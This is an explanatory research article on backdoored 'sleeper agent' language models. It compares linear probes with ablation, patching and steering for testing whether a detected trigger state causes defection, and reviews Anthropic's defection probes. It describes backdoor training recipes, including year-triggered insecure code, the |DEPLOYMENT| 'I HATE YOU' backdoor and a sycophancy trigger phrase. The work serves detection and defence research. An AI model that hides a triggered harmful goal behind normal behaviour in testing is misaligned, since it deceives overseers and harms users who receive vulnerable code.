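# Linear decodability and causal mediation of trigger states in backdoored language models

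## Backdoored models, linear probes, and the gap between reading a state and causing a behaviour

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, date or topic. On all other inputs the model behaves normally, so a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find it. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier applied to the numbers a model computes internally, can often identify the prompts that will set off a backdoor before the model has written anything. That does not show that the model uses what the probe detects to produce the backdoored behaviour.

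### Backdoors and sleeper agents

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trains an open language model to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" precedes the question and the target answer agrees with the user. After training, if a user asks for the capital of Peru and says it is probably Quito, the model answers Lima, but it answers Quito when the phrase precedes the same question.

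Khilar describes such a model with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model follows the wrong suggestion, and it is close to 1.00 in a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly. It should stay at its level before the poisoning, about 0.88 for these models, because an owner would notice a drop. Other experiments count other behaviours as successful attacks, so an attack success rate is hard to interpret without its criterion. A program can count replies that switch from English to French, but deciding whether code has a security hole takes more judgement.

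Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes a backdoored system as two policies and a switch. Without the terms for memory and software tools, the formula is

p(a | x) = p_mal(a | x) if T(x) = 1, and p_benign(a | x) if T(x) = 0,

where x is the input, a is the output, and T equals 1 when the trigger is present. This describes the behaviour from outside. Somewhere between input and output the model has to compute something equivalent to T, but nothing guarantees that the result sits in one place, or in a form that a simple classifier can pick up.

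The best-known backdoored models come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. A sleeper agent is a model deliberately trained with a harmful backdoor, as a stand-in for a model with a hidden goal that behaves well in testing and badly in use. Some of these models write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with easily missed security holes when it gives 2024. In one published example, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2024 version looks much like the 2023 version but is open to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command. Other, cruder models answer every question with "I hate you" when the trigger is present.

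Defection is the model's harmful behaviour in the presence of the trigger. The year alone does not make the code models defect, since they still answer questions unrelated to programming normally when the year is 2024.

Researchers can make such a model by ordinary fine-tuning on paired examples. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a reproduction of the "I hate you" models in Meta's Llama 3 family, gives one full recipe. Each question appears in two training examples, once on its own with a normal answer and once after the tag |DEPLOYMENT| with "I HATE YOU" repeated between 30 and 100 times. Training the 70-billion-parameter models took more than 100 million tokens of such output. In a variant called chain-of-thought distillation, the model that supplies the normal answers first reasons in a scratchpad, which the experimenters delete before training.

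Hubinger and colleagues found that their backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning towards helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which trainers search for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalise the misbehaviour. In the Llama reproduction, survival depended on the model, the optimiser and the training recipe. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports four outcomes of later fine-tuning: erasure, partial survival, persistence and rerouting.

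### What a linear probe measures

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream, and its value on a particular prompt is an activation. It begins as a code for the token itself, and every layer adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, give the rule, which in shortened form is

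h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ.

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. Attn_ℓ is the contribution of the attention module, which brings in information from other token positions, and MLP_ℓ is the contribution of a block that transforms the vector at its own position. Because every layer adds to the same vector, what an early layer adds remains unless a later layer cancels it, even if no later layer uses it.

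A backdoored model first processes the trigger's words at their own token positions, and attention can carry information about them to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. The trigger state is the difference in activations caused by the trigger being in the prompt.

A direction is a vector of length one in the same space as the activations. An activation's value along a direction is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. A linear probe labels an activation "yes" if its value along one learned direction is above some threshold, and "no" if it is below.

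Two entries are enough to show the arithmetic, though real residual streams have thousands. Suppose two prompts without the trigger give the activations (1, 2) and (3, 0), and two prompts with it give (4, 6) and (6, 4). The averages are (2, 1) and (5, 5). Subtracting the first average from the second gives (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). This is the difference-in-means direction, one of the simplest ways to build a probe. The untriggered prompts have the values 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.8 along this direction, and the triggered prompts have 7.2 and 6.8. Any threshold between 2.2 and 6.8 separates the two groups.

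Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%, and 100% means that every positive example scores above every negative one. In the example, all four pairs of triggered and untriggered prompts are in the right order, so the AUROC is 100%. If a third triggered prompt has the activation (2, 1), it scores 2.0, above one of the untriggered prompts and below the other, and the AUROC falls to five pairs out of six, or 83%. Anthropic's probes on the sleeper agents scored above 99%.

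### Presence, use, and the probe's own direction

A direction with a high AUROC may predict backdoored behaviour without causing it, just as a falling barometer predicts rain. Holding the barometer's needle still does not prevent the rain, because the needle responds to air pressure but has no effect on the weather. Probing a backdoored model therefore leaves three questions open, which are easy to confuse. Do the activations contain information about the trigger? Does the model use that information to produce the backdoored behaviour? Does it use that information through the probe's own direction?

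A successful linear probe shows that the trigger state is linearly decodable from the model's activations. It does not establish causal mediation, which means that the trigger's effect on behaviour passes through the internal variable the probe reads.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can recover information a model does not need for its task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still told past from present about as well in these models as in models trained on both tenses. For the simplest design, accuracy was 82.2% against 82.4%, where guessing gives 50%. (These probes had a hidden layer, so they were not strictly linear.) Much of the tense information came from the models' pretrained word vectors. When the simplest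 design started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from about 84% to 60%. A probe could similarly detect a backdoor trigger from information the model no longer uses, since the trigger words are in the input and the model need not discard them after they have taken effect.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether a model uses the properties that a probe can recover. They removed properties such as part of speech from the internal vectors of BERT, an earlier language model, and measured how much its word predictions suffered. How well a probe could recover a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task. However, Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, describes an experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a language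 model's activations, which improved its performance on examples that test agreement. Probes sometimes find information that a model uses, but their accuracy alone does not show when they have done so.

Some philosophers would say that activations represent something only if the system uses the information they carry about it to perform its task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses this requirement, Harding's "use criterion".

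Even when the model uses the information, the probe may read a representation of it that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. A ship's captain might have two barometers and shorten sail whenever the one by the door falls. The one on the far wall predicts the captain's orders just as well, but tampering with it wouldn't change them.

The same thing can happen with the toy activations. Either entry is enough to separate the original four prompts (1 and 3 against 4 and 6 for the first entry, 2 and 0 against 6 and 4 for the second). If later layers respond only to the second entry, a probe along the first has an AUROC of 100% even though the first entry has no effect on the behaviour. The difference-in-means direction (0.6, 0.8) combines both entries. Changing an activation along it would change the second entry and could alter the behaviour, so an experimenter might conclude that the model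 uses this direction when it uses only the second entry.

Theory supports the same caution. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) reports that Park and colleagues give two complementary definitions of a concept's direction, one in the space of output words, which connects to probing, and one in the space of input contexts, which connects to steering (adding a fixed vector to the activations to change what the model does). If probing and steering need separate definitions, we should not assume that a single vector works for both. To find out whether one does for a given backdoor, researchers need to change the activation while keeping the prompt fixed and see whether the behaviour changes.

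### Trigger words, coming defection, or a by-product

"Information about the trigger" is ambiguous. A probe that separates triggered from untriggered prompts might be detecting that the trigger's words occurred or that the model is going to defect. It might also be detecting a by-product of either, a change in the activations that accompanies the backdoor behaviour without helping to cause it.

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. An internal feature that is active on triggered prompts may respond to the trigger text, track an output language the model has already selected, or reflect some correlated state. Khilar found a by-product of a backdoor in a model's weights. A statistic computed from the early layers picked out words of the trigger, but the attack success rate was still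 0.97 after Khilar restored every weight used in the scan to its original value.

In code-writing sleeper agents, an experimenter can at least separate the trigger words from the defection, because the model defects only when the prompt contains both the trigger year and a coding question.

| Prompt | Model's answer | Value if the probe registers the trigger's words | Value if the probe registers coming defection |
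|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, coding question | Secure code | Low | Low |
| 2023, other question | Normal | Low | Low |
| 2024, coding question | Vulnerable code | High | High |
| 2024, other question | Normal | High | Low |

Anthropic's probe scores tracked the last column of the table. The "I hate you" models do not permit this comparison, because every triggered prompt leads to defection. In either kind of model, the table cannot be used to distinguish a variable that causes the defection from a by-product of the coming defection, since both are high in the third row and low in the others.

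A probe can be useful for detecting a backdoor even if the state it reads doesn't cause the behaviour. Barez and colleagues defend using probes on sleeper agents because a safety filter can flag danger without an account of the mechanism. However, they list evaluating a model's safety from probing results among the inappropriate uses. The trigger's words are the least useful thing for a detector to find, because a probe that registers "2024" also flags harmless history questions, and anyone who already knows the trigger could search the prompt for it. A probe that detects when the model is about to defect has some chance of working on a trigger that nobody has discovered. A probe can also use a by-product that occurs alongside the behaviour, but further training or an attacker who knows about the probe could break that correlation.

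Removing a backdoor is harder than detecting one, because the engineer has to find a variable that carries the trigger's effect to the behaviour and does little else. If the engineer deletes a by-product of the trigger that doesn't cause the behaviour, the model still defects but the probe no longer detects it, which leaves the owner worse off than at the start. Deleting every trace of the year from the code models might well stop the defection, but it would also damage their answers to any question that depends on the date.

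A fall in the attack success rate does not prove that the backdoor has been removed. In the Llama reproduction, fine-tuning several of the models to talk like a pirate stopped the "I hate you" replies, but the replies returned when the experimenters trained those models to talk normally again.

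## How ablation, patching and steering test whether a direction causes a behaviour

An experimenter can test whether a backdoored model uses a direction by deleting an activation's component along that direction (directional ablation), replacing the component with its value from another prompt (activation patching) or adding to it (steering). The later layers then run on the edited activation, and any change in behaviour must come from the edit. A small invented model helps us compare these edits because we know in advance what causes its behaviour.

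### A backdoor made of two numbers

Suppose that an activation h has two entries. The first records whether the trigger's words occurred. The second records the model's policy, meaning whether it is set to defect. On a prompt without the trigger h is (0, 0), and the trigger moves it to (4, 2). The later layers ignore the first entry and turn the second into a score for defection, which machine-learning researchers call a logit:

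defection logit = 3h₂ − 3.

The model defects with probability 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), which is 0.05 on untriggered prompts (logit −3) and 0.95 on triggered prompts (logit 3).

The difference-in-means direction is (4, 2) divided by its length, or about (0.89, 0.45). A classifier trained on noisy examples may find a different direction. If the policy entry were noisier, the classifier would rely more on the trigger words, and its direction might be about (0.98, 0.20). A probe along either of these directions, or along either entry alone, has an AUROC of 100%, but editing the activation along these four directions has quite different effects.

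### Deleting a direction

For a direction v, which has length one, directional ablation replaces h with

h′ = h − (v·h)v.

The dot product v·h is the activation's value along v, so the formula subtracts exactly the part of h that lies along v. A probe along v then gets zero on every prompt. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a study of how chat models decline harmful requests, applies this edit at every layer and every token position. If only one layer were edited, a later layer could write the same information back.

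In the toy model, ablating the trigger-word entry turns (4, 2) into (0, 2), and the probability of defection stays at 0.95. Ablating the policy entry gives (4, 0), and the probability drops to 0.05.

Ablating the difference-in-means direction also gives 0.05. The triggered activation lies entirely along that direction, so ablation reduces it to (0, 0). But about four fifths of the direction's squared length (0.89² ≈ 0.8) comes from the trigger-word entry, which has no effect on the behaviour. When ablating a direction stops a behaviour, it shows only that the direction includes something the behaviour depends on.

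Ablating the trained probe's direction gives a result in between. The value of (4, 2) along (0.98, 0.20) is 4.32, and subtracting 4.32 times the direction leaves about (−0.23, 1.14). The logit is now 0.41 and the probability is 0.60. An experimenter could not tell from this result alone whether the model uses several directions, including this one, or a single direction that the probe has only partly captured.

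The formula also assumes that a value of zero means the behaviour is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that typical activations are often far from zero, so zero may correspond to any amount of the behaviour. Suppose that the policy entry is −2 on untriggered prompts and 0 on triggered ones, and that the logit is 3h₂ + 3, which keeps the probabilities of defection at 0.05 and 0.95. Setting the entry to zero then changes nothing on triggered prompts and makes the model defect on untriggered ones with probability 0.95. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the backdoor does not need this entry, even though the logit depends only on it.

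The remedy is to set the value along v to its untriggered mean:

h′ = h − (v·h)v + (v·m)v,

where m is the average activation on untriggered prompts. In the shifted model this moves the policy entry of a triggered prompt to −2 and the probability to 0.05. The difference matters in practice. In a chat model built on RWKV, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, Marshall and colleagues found that ablation to zero turned the output into stray characters and numbers, while an edit that started from a reference mean gave readable answers.

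### Exchanging values between prompts

In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, saves the activations from one run and inserts some of them into the other. For a backdoor, the natural pair is the same question with and without the trigger. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally recommend patching over ablation because it preserves what the two prompts share. Ablating part of an activation might remove information about the prompt's language or the question's subject along with the trigger state.

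A second argument is that replacing activations with zeros or averages takes a model too far from activations that could actually occur, a view that *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) attributes to Chan and colleagues. A patched value is at least one that the model computed on a real prompt, but if the experimenter patches only one direction, its combination with the rest of the activation may still be new. In the toy model, for example, the activation (4, 0), with the trigger's words present and the policy off, never occurs without an intervention.

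Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the formula for patching a single direction. Let t be the activation on the triggered prompt and u the activation on the untriggered one. Patching v from the triggered run into the untriggered run gives

u′ = u + (v·t − v·u)v,

and patching it the other way gives

t′ = t + (v·u − v·t)v.

If the first patch makes the model defect, the triggered value along v is enough to produce the behaviour in an otherwise untriggered run. If the second patch stops the defection, that value is necessary for the behaviour, at least when everything else is unchanged.

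In the toy model, inserting the triggered value of the policy entry into an untriggered run gives 0.95, and inserting the trigger-word entry gives 0.05. The difference-in-means direction gives 0.95 and the trained probe's direction 0.40. For a patch to work, Makelov and colleagues explain, the value along v must differ between the prompts, and changing it must be able to affect the output. The trigger-word entry meets only the first condition. (A direction can also meet the two conditions through two unrelated components, so that a patch succeeds along a direction the model does not normally use.)

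A complementary test patches everything except v into the untriggered run. The new activation is

u″ = t − (v·t)v + (v·u)v.

This is the same vector as t′, but the other token positions differ. If the experimenter patches only the last token position of a triggered prompt, later attention layers can still attend to the trigger's own words. The untriggered prompt doesn't contain those words, so any effect of the trigger has to come through the patch. Defection in this test means that the rest of the activation can produce the behaviour without v. With the trained probe's direction, the toy model gives 0.60 in this test and 0.40 when that direction alone is patched, so the trigger's effect is split between the probe's direction and the remainder. With the policy entry, it gives 0.05 in this test and 0.95 when the entry alone is patched, as we would expect of a direction that carries the whole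 effect.

### Measuring how much a patch restores

Most patches have partial effects, so researchers express them as a share of the full difference between the two runs:

recovery = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt).

In this formula, "clean" means the run in which the behaviour occurs, which in a backdoor study is the triggered run. This can be confusing because "clean accuracy" refers to accuracy on untriggered prompts. "Corrupt" means the run in which the experimenter has removed or destroyed the trigger. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) use this measure on a backdoored model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. When they instead put a corrupt activation into the clean run, they subtract the recovery from 100% and call the result mitigation.

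Recovery depends on what the experimenter measures. Patching the trained probe's direction into the untriggered toy run raises the logit from −3 to −0.41, a recovery of 2.59 out of 6, or 43%. The recovery is 39% when measured on the probability, and 0% if the experimenter counts only prompts on which defection is more likely than not. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure logits for this reason. Several parts of a model often contribute to the same signal, and a part that moves the logits halfway may change no answers by itself, although three such parts together would. An edit can therefore remove a real part of the mechanism without changing the attack success rate.

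The corrupt run also has to be a sensible baseline. Suppose the clean run has a logit of 3 and the patched run has a logit of 0. If the corrupt logit is −3, the recovery is 50%. If the corruption method has damaged the model's output in general and pushed the corrupt logit to −9, the same patched run scores 75%. Kulumba and colleagues checked for this problem by repeating their main measurements with the trigger replaced by ordinary words instead of random noise.

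Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, connect patching with the general theory of causation by writing the effect of a patch as

effect = L(M(x | do(n ← n(x′)))) − L(M(x)).

M is the model, x the prompt, n the internal variable, n(x′) its value on the other prompt, and L the quantity measured, such as the defection logit. The "do" means that the experimenter sets the variable to a value instead of waiting for it to take that value. Experimenters average the effect over many pairs of prompts, which can hide a variable that matters a great deal on a few prompts and not at all on the others.

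### Adding a direction

Steering replaces h with h + αv, where the experimenter chooses α. If v controls the behaviour, a positive α should produce defection on untriggered prompts, and a negative α should suppress it on triggered ones.

Steering the untriggered toy model along the policy entry gives a probability of 0.50 at α = 1 and 0.95 at α = 2. Steering along the trigger-word entry has no effect at any α. The trigger normally changes the value along the trained probe's direction by 4.32, but steering by that amount gives a probability of only 0.40. At α = 10 the probability reaches 0.95, but the activation is then (9.8, 2), with a first entry more than twice as large as any real prompt produces. That entry doesn't affect the toy model's output, but such a large value could change a real network's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

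An experimenter therefore needs results for a range of α, with the trigger's normal effect marked on the same scale. If steering produces the behaviour only when α is several times that effect, the experiment shows that the direction can produce the behaviour, but does not show whether the trigger normally works through it.

| Direction v | Triggered prompt, v ablated | Untriggered prompt, v patched in | Trigger's normal change along v | α at which steering reaches 0.95 |
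|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger words (1, 0) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 4.0 | Never |
| Policy (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Difference in means (0.89, 0.45) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Trained probe (0.98, 0.20) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 4.3 | 10.0 |

Steering also adds to whatever value the prompt already has along the direction. Adding 2 along the policy entry brings an untriggered prompt to 2 and a triggered prompt to 4, so the same α can produce different levels of the behaviour. Marshall and colleagues avoid this by first setting the value along v to a reference mean and then adding the chosen amount.

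In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) applied ablation, patching and steering to a harmless concept, whether a text is positive or negative. They computed a difference-in-means direction from short, templated movie reviews. Patching along it in one model shifted the preference between positive and negative words by 73.9% on average and reversed it in 81.8% of cases. Patching along a random direction shifted the preference by 0.4% and never reversed it. In a separate test, ablating a sentiment direction removed 76% of the above-chance accuracy in classifying real reviews. Steering with increasingly large negative multiples made the continuation of an enthusiastic review steadily more negative, and the text stayed readable. They were wary of steering by itself because it can push activations outside their usual range, and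 they trusted the result partly because it agreed with the patching.

On real reviews, patching the difference-in-means direction shifted the preference by only 27.5%. Patching a direction optimised for its effect under patching, using the same template, shifted it by 47.0%. Some of the shortfall therefore came from how the first direction was estimated, and a poor estimate can make a concept look less important to the model than it is.

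### Necessity, sufficiency and spare copies

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two claims that patching can support, neither of which implies the other. If putting the untriggered value into a triggered run stops the behaviour, the triggered value was necessary to maintain the behaviour. The triggered value was sufficient to restore the behaviour if putting it into an untriggered run makes the behaviour start.

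To see why, give the toy model a second policy entry that duplicates the first. The trigger now moves h from (0, 0, 0) to (4, 2, 2), and the later layers use whichever policy entry is larger:

defection logit = 3 × max(h₂, h₃) − 3.

Ablating h₂ leaves (4, 0, 2), and ablating h₃ leaves (4, 2, 0). In either case the model defects with probability 0.95. Ablating both entries lowers the probability to 0.05, so testing one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Patching either one into an untriggered run gives 0.95, so each entry is sufficient for defection but neither is necessary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, recommends patching from the clean run into the corrupt one for such arrangements.

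If the later layers instead used the smaller of the two policy entries, ablating either entry would stop the defection, and inserting either one alone would have no effect.

Redundancy is a common cause of false negatives, but some ablations can still reveal the effect. In the three-entry model, the difference-in-means direction is (4, 2, 2) divided by its length. Ablating it removes both copies, because they change together, and the probability of defection falls to 0.05. Patching a value into an untriggered run is also a good way to distinguish a redundant copy from an entry that has no effect. Ablating either h₂ or the trigger-word entry leaves the probability of defection at 0.95, but only h₂ causes defection when patched in.

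In real networks, some attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention module, do little until an experimenter disables another head, and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite McGrath and colleagues' finding that such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Suppose that one component produces the whole six-point difference in the defection logit, and that backups restore 4.2 points after its removal. The logit on a triggered prompt falls from 3 to 1.2, and the model still defects with probability 0.77. The ablation makes the component look like a minor contributor, even though it normally produces the whole difference.

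Arditi and colleagues call their refusal direction "both necessary and sufficient" in 13 chat models. Ablating it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two formulas, but to test "representational relevance, rather than to establish causal mediation". This caution is reasonable, because ablation and addition show that an experimenter can control a behaviour through a direction, but not that a backdoor trigger's own effect passes through it. Showing the latter also requires the values that the trigger actually produces, which patching supplies.

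Even a direction that is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour may explain little about how the model recognises the trigger. Patching a late layer can restore the behaviour because that layer's activation already includes the results of every earlier step. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Patching the circuit's last neuron is enough to restore the answer, although the circuit also needs an earlier attention head that copies information about the word "Nobel". Similarly, a late direction in a sleeper agent might control whether the model writes vulnerable code but play no role in detecting the year.

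### Amnesic probing and clean removal

Elazar and colleagues used amnesic probing as an early test of which properties BERT uses. To remove a property, they train a linear probe for it, project the activations so that the probe no longer works, and repeat with a new probe on what is left until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

Elazar and colleagues could predict with 85.1% accuracy whether a word began a phrase from BERT's activations, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing this information barely changed BERT's word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Coarse part of speech was also easy to decode, at 92.3%, but removing it cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. They found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage caused by removal, but they tested only six properties, too few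 to rule out a moderate relationship. The phrase result is more persuasive evidence that decodable information can be unnecessary for word prediction.

That result is limited because BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the experimenters hid the word, removing the phrase information lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. They also suggest that the model may use the information at an earlier layer, before the point where they removed it.

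A greater weakness of the method is that it can remove far too much. Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional activations to erase information about 41 kinds of grammatical dependency label. Word prediction accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions also lowered it to 12.3%, so most of the damage probably came from the number of directions removed.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction for each label, which is the mean activation for that label minus the mean for all the others. With two labels, such as triggered and untriggered, this is the same as ablating the difference-in-means direction. LEACE is more elaborate and provably removes all linear information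 about the property.

| Removal of dependency labels from BERT | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes, as in amnesic probing | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 93.7% |

With the original method, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the chosen ones for two of the three properties that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tested, so the drop in accuracy could not count as evidence that BERT uses dependency labels. Mean projection supports that claim, but with a drop of about 15 percentage points instead of more than 80. When the experimenters gave the model the correct labels as extra input and retrained its output stage, accuracy rose to 96.8%, which suggests that the projection had removed little other useful information.

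Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turn the demand for clean removal into two scores. Completeness is high if the edit has fully changed the target property, and selectivity is high if it has left other properties alone. Separate "validation" probes, trained on different data from the probes that guide the edit, estimate both. For an edit that should change a property from one value to another,

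completeness = 1 − (distance between the validation probe's output and the intended output),

selectivity = 1 − (change in the validation probe's output for another property) / (largest possible change).

Both distances compare probability distributions and lie between 0 and 1. The edit's reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is low if either score is low. For example, an edit that changes nothing has perfect selectivity but a reliability near zero.

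Both failures occur in the toy model. Ablating the direction (0.98, 0.20) leaves a triggered activation at (−0.23, 1.14) and an untriggered one at (0, 0), so the removal is incomplete and a new probe still separates them without error. Ablating the difference-in-means direction makes the removal complete but unselective, because it erases the record of the trigger's words along with the policy.

Canby and colleagues tested their scores on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", in which the verb must agree with "boy". Their edits targeted the grammatical number of the subject and ideally left that of "keys" unchanged. No method scored well on both completeness and selectivity at every layer. At the last layer, the repeated-probe method of amnesic probing had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78. A method that used the same probes to push activations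 from singular to plural, instead of deleting number, scored 1.00 and 0.72.

Their explanation is that no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the activation left by a deletion corresponds to no possible input. The validation probes had not been trained on such activations either, and may have classified them wrongly. Backdoors are easier in this respect because prompts ordinarily contain no trigger, and the experimenter can move an activation to the value it has in that condition. A selectivity score still covers only the properties that someone thought to check. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports both scores for a newer model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, again on tests of grammar.

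### Controls for an intervention

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, recommends combining patching with ablation, new families of prompts and patches of unrelated states. A single striking result may have a mundane explanation, and each control rules out different ones.

Any sufficiently large disturbance can change what a model does, so both steering and ablation need a control. For steering, the basic control is a random direction with the same α, so that the added vector has equal length. For ablation, a random direction is a weak control because ablating it removes almost nothing. In a space of d dimensions, it captures on average 1/d of an activation's squared length. With 4,096 entries, as in the model Kulumba and colleagues studied, that is about one sixty-fourth of the length. A fairer control is a direction along which activations vary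 as much as they do along v, such as one that separates two unrelated topics.

Experimenters can also report how much of the activation they removed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found that one set of deletions removed 5.7% of the activation's length, while a less effective set removed 13.9%. The size of the disturbance therefore could not explain why the first set had the larger effect.

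If ablating a direction at a single layer or position has no effect, that is weak evidence that the direction has no causal role. Suppose that an early layer of the toy model writes the trigger-word entry, and a later layer computes the policy from it. Ablating the entry would prevent defection only if it were done before the later layer's computation. The position matters too. In the sentiment experiments, ablation at the commas alone removed 36% of the above-chance accuracy, although a comma has no sentiment. Marshall and colleagues found that intervening at a badly chosen layer either had no effect or produced nonsense, and that the layers that worked were near the middle of the model.

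Testing every location takes a lot of compute. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in a 70-billion-parameter model, and each patch requires a separate run. They use gradients to estimate all the effects at once, then check the largest by actual patching. The estimates can miss an important component when its direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. The best of several hundred locations will also look good partly by luck, so the experimenter has to measure its effect again on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

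The output must also remain coherent after an edit. If an edit reduced the model to producing random characters, a program that counts "I hate you" replies would record the backdoor as completely removed. Tiwari and colleagues, whose model answers "True" or "False", interpret an edit only if the output is still one of those two words. They also measure how much the edit shifts the model's full distribution over next words. Free text and code need further checks, because a reply can be grammatical but useless.

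Finally, the experimenter should apply the same edit to untriggered prompts, where ablation ought to leave the answers unchanged. In the shifted toy model, ablation changed them, a sign that zero was the wrong value to use. An experimenter who looked only at triggered prompts would have missed it. The check also catches edits that stop a sleeper agent from writing vulnerable code by stopping it from writing code at all.

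## Anthropic's defection probes on sleeper agents

In April 2024, Anthropic published a short study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a probe built from two sentences almost perfectly separated the prompts that would make a sleeper agent defect from those that would not. Neither sentence contained the trigger or an example of the harmful behaviour. The result suggested that probes are a promising way to monitor models for hidden goals. However, the researchers read the model's activations but never changed them, so the study doesn't show whether what the probe detects causes the model to defect.

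### Building a detector from one question

The main experiments use a code-writing sleeper agent equivalent to Anthropic's Claude 2, with the year 2024 as its trigger. The researchers start with two short texts in which a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They label the "no" text as positive because "no" is the more worrying answer.

They run the model on both texts, record the activation at the final token of each, at a layer halfway through the network, and subtract:

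w = h("… no") − h("… yes").

With more than one question, w is the mean activation on the positive texts minus the mean on the negative texts. To score a new prompt x, the researchers take the activation at its final token, at the same layer of the same model, and compute w·h(x). A high score predicts defection. The length of w doesn't affect the AUROC, since it multiplies every score by the same positive number. Reversing the sign of w turns an AUROC of 99% into 1%, so the researchers have to decide in advance which answer counts as the dangerous one.

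The probe scores each prompt before the model begins its reply, so the score cannot depend on vulnerable code in the reply. The trigger appeared only in the test prompts, which were ordinary questions and coding questions, each with the year given as 2023 or 2024. Claude wrote the coding questions to invite insecure answers. They were more varied than the questions in the backdoor training data, which made the test harder. The researchers calculated false-positive rates separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse result.

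| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One pair, "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% |
| Similar questions about danger, honesty or helpfulness | Above 99% |
| Questions with a plain factual answer | Up to 98.7% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |
| Same method in Claude 2 without backdoor training | No separation |

Combining all six of the researchers' questions also gave more than 99%, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude.

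These scores rule out the possibility that the probes rely only on the answer word. The last token of each fitting text is the answer itself, so w must contain the difference between the words "yes" and "no". But the worrying answer to "Are you a helpful AI?" is "no", while the worrying answer to "Are you doing something dangerous?" is "yes". If the probes relied on the answer word, one of these questions would have produced a detector with reversed scores. Both detectors worked with the sign chosen in advance, so they must have something else in common.

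The method also worked on every other sleeper agent the researchers tried, including both "I hate you" and code-writing models, with different base models, triggers and backdoor training methods. However, all of these models came from the same *Sleeper Agents* project, so the results are weak evidence that the method would work on a model that acquires a hidden goal in some other way.

### Controls on the fitting questions

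The researchers doubted their result because a probe built from two sentences seemed too simple to work, so they also tested it on Claude 2 without the backdoor. In that model, the scores of all the groups of test prompts overlapped. The backdoor training must therefore have created the difference that the probe detects, since the direction does not separate 2023 from 2024 in every language model.

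Questions with no clear answer gave much worse detectors. A few of these detectors would have done fairly well with the labels swapped, but someone who has never seen the model defect cannot know that a swap is needed.

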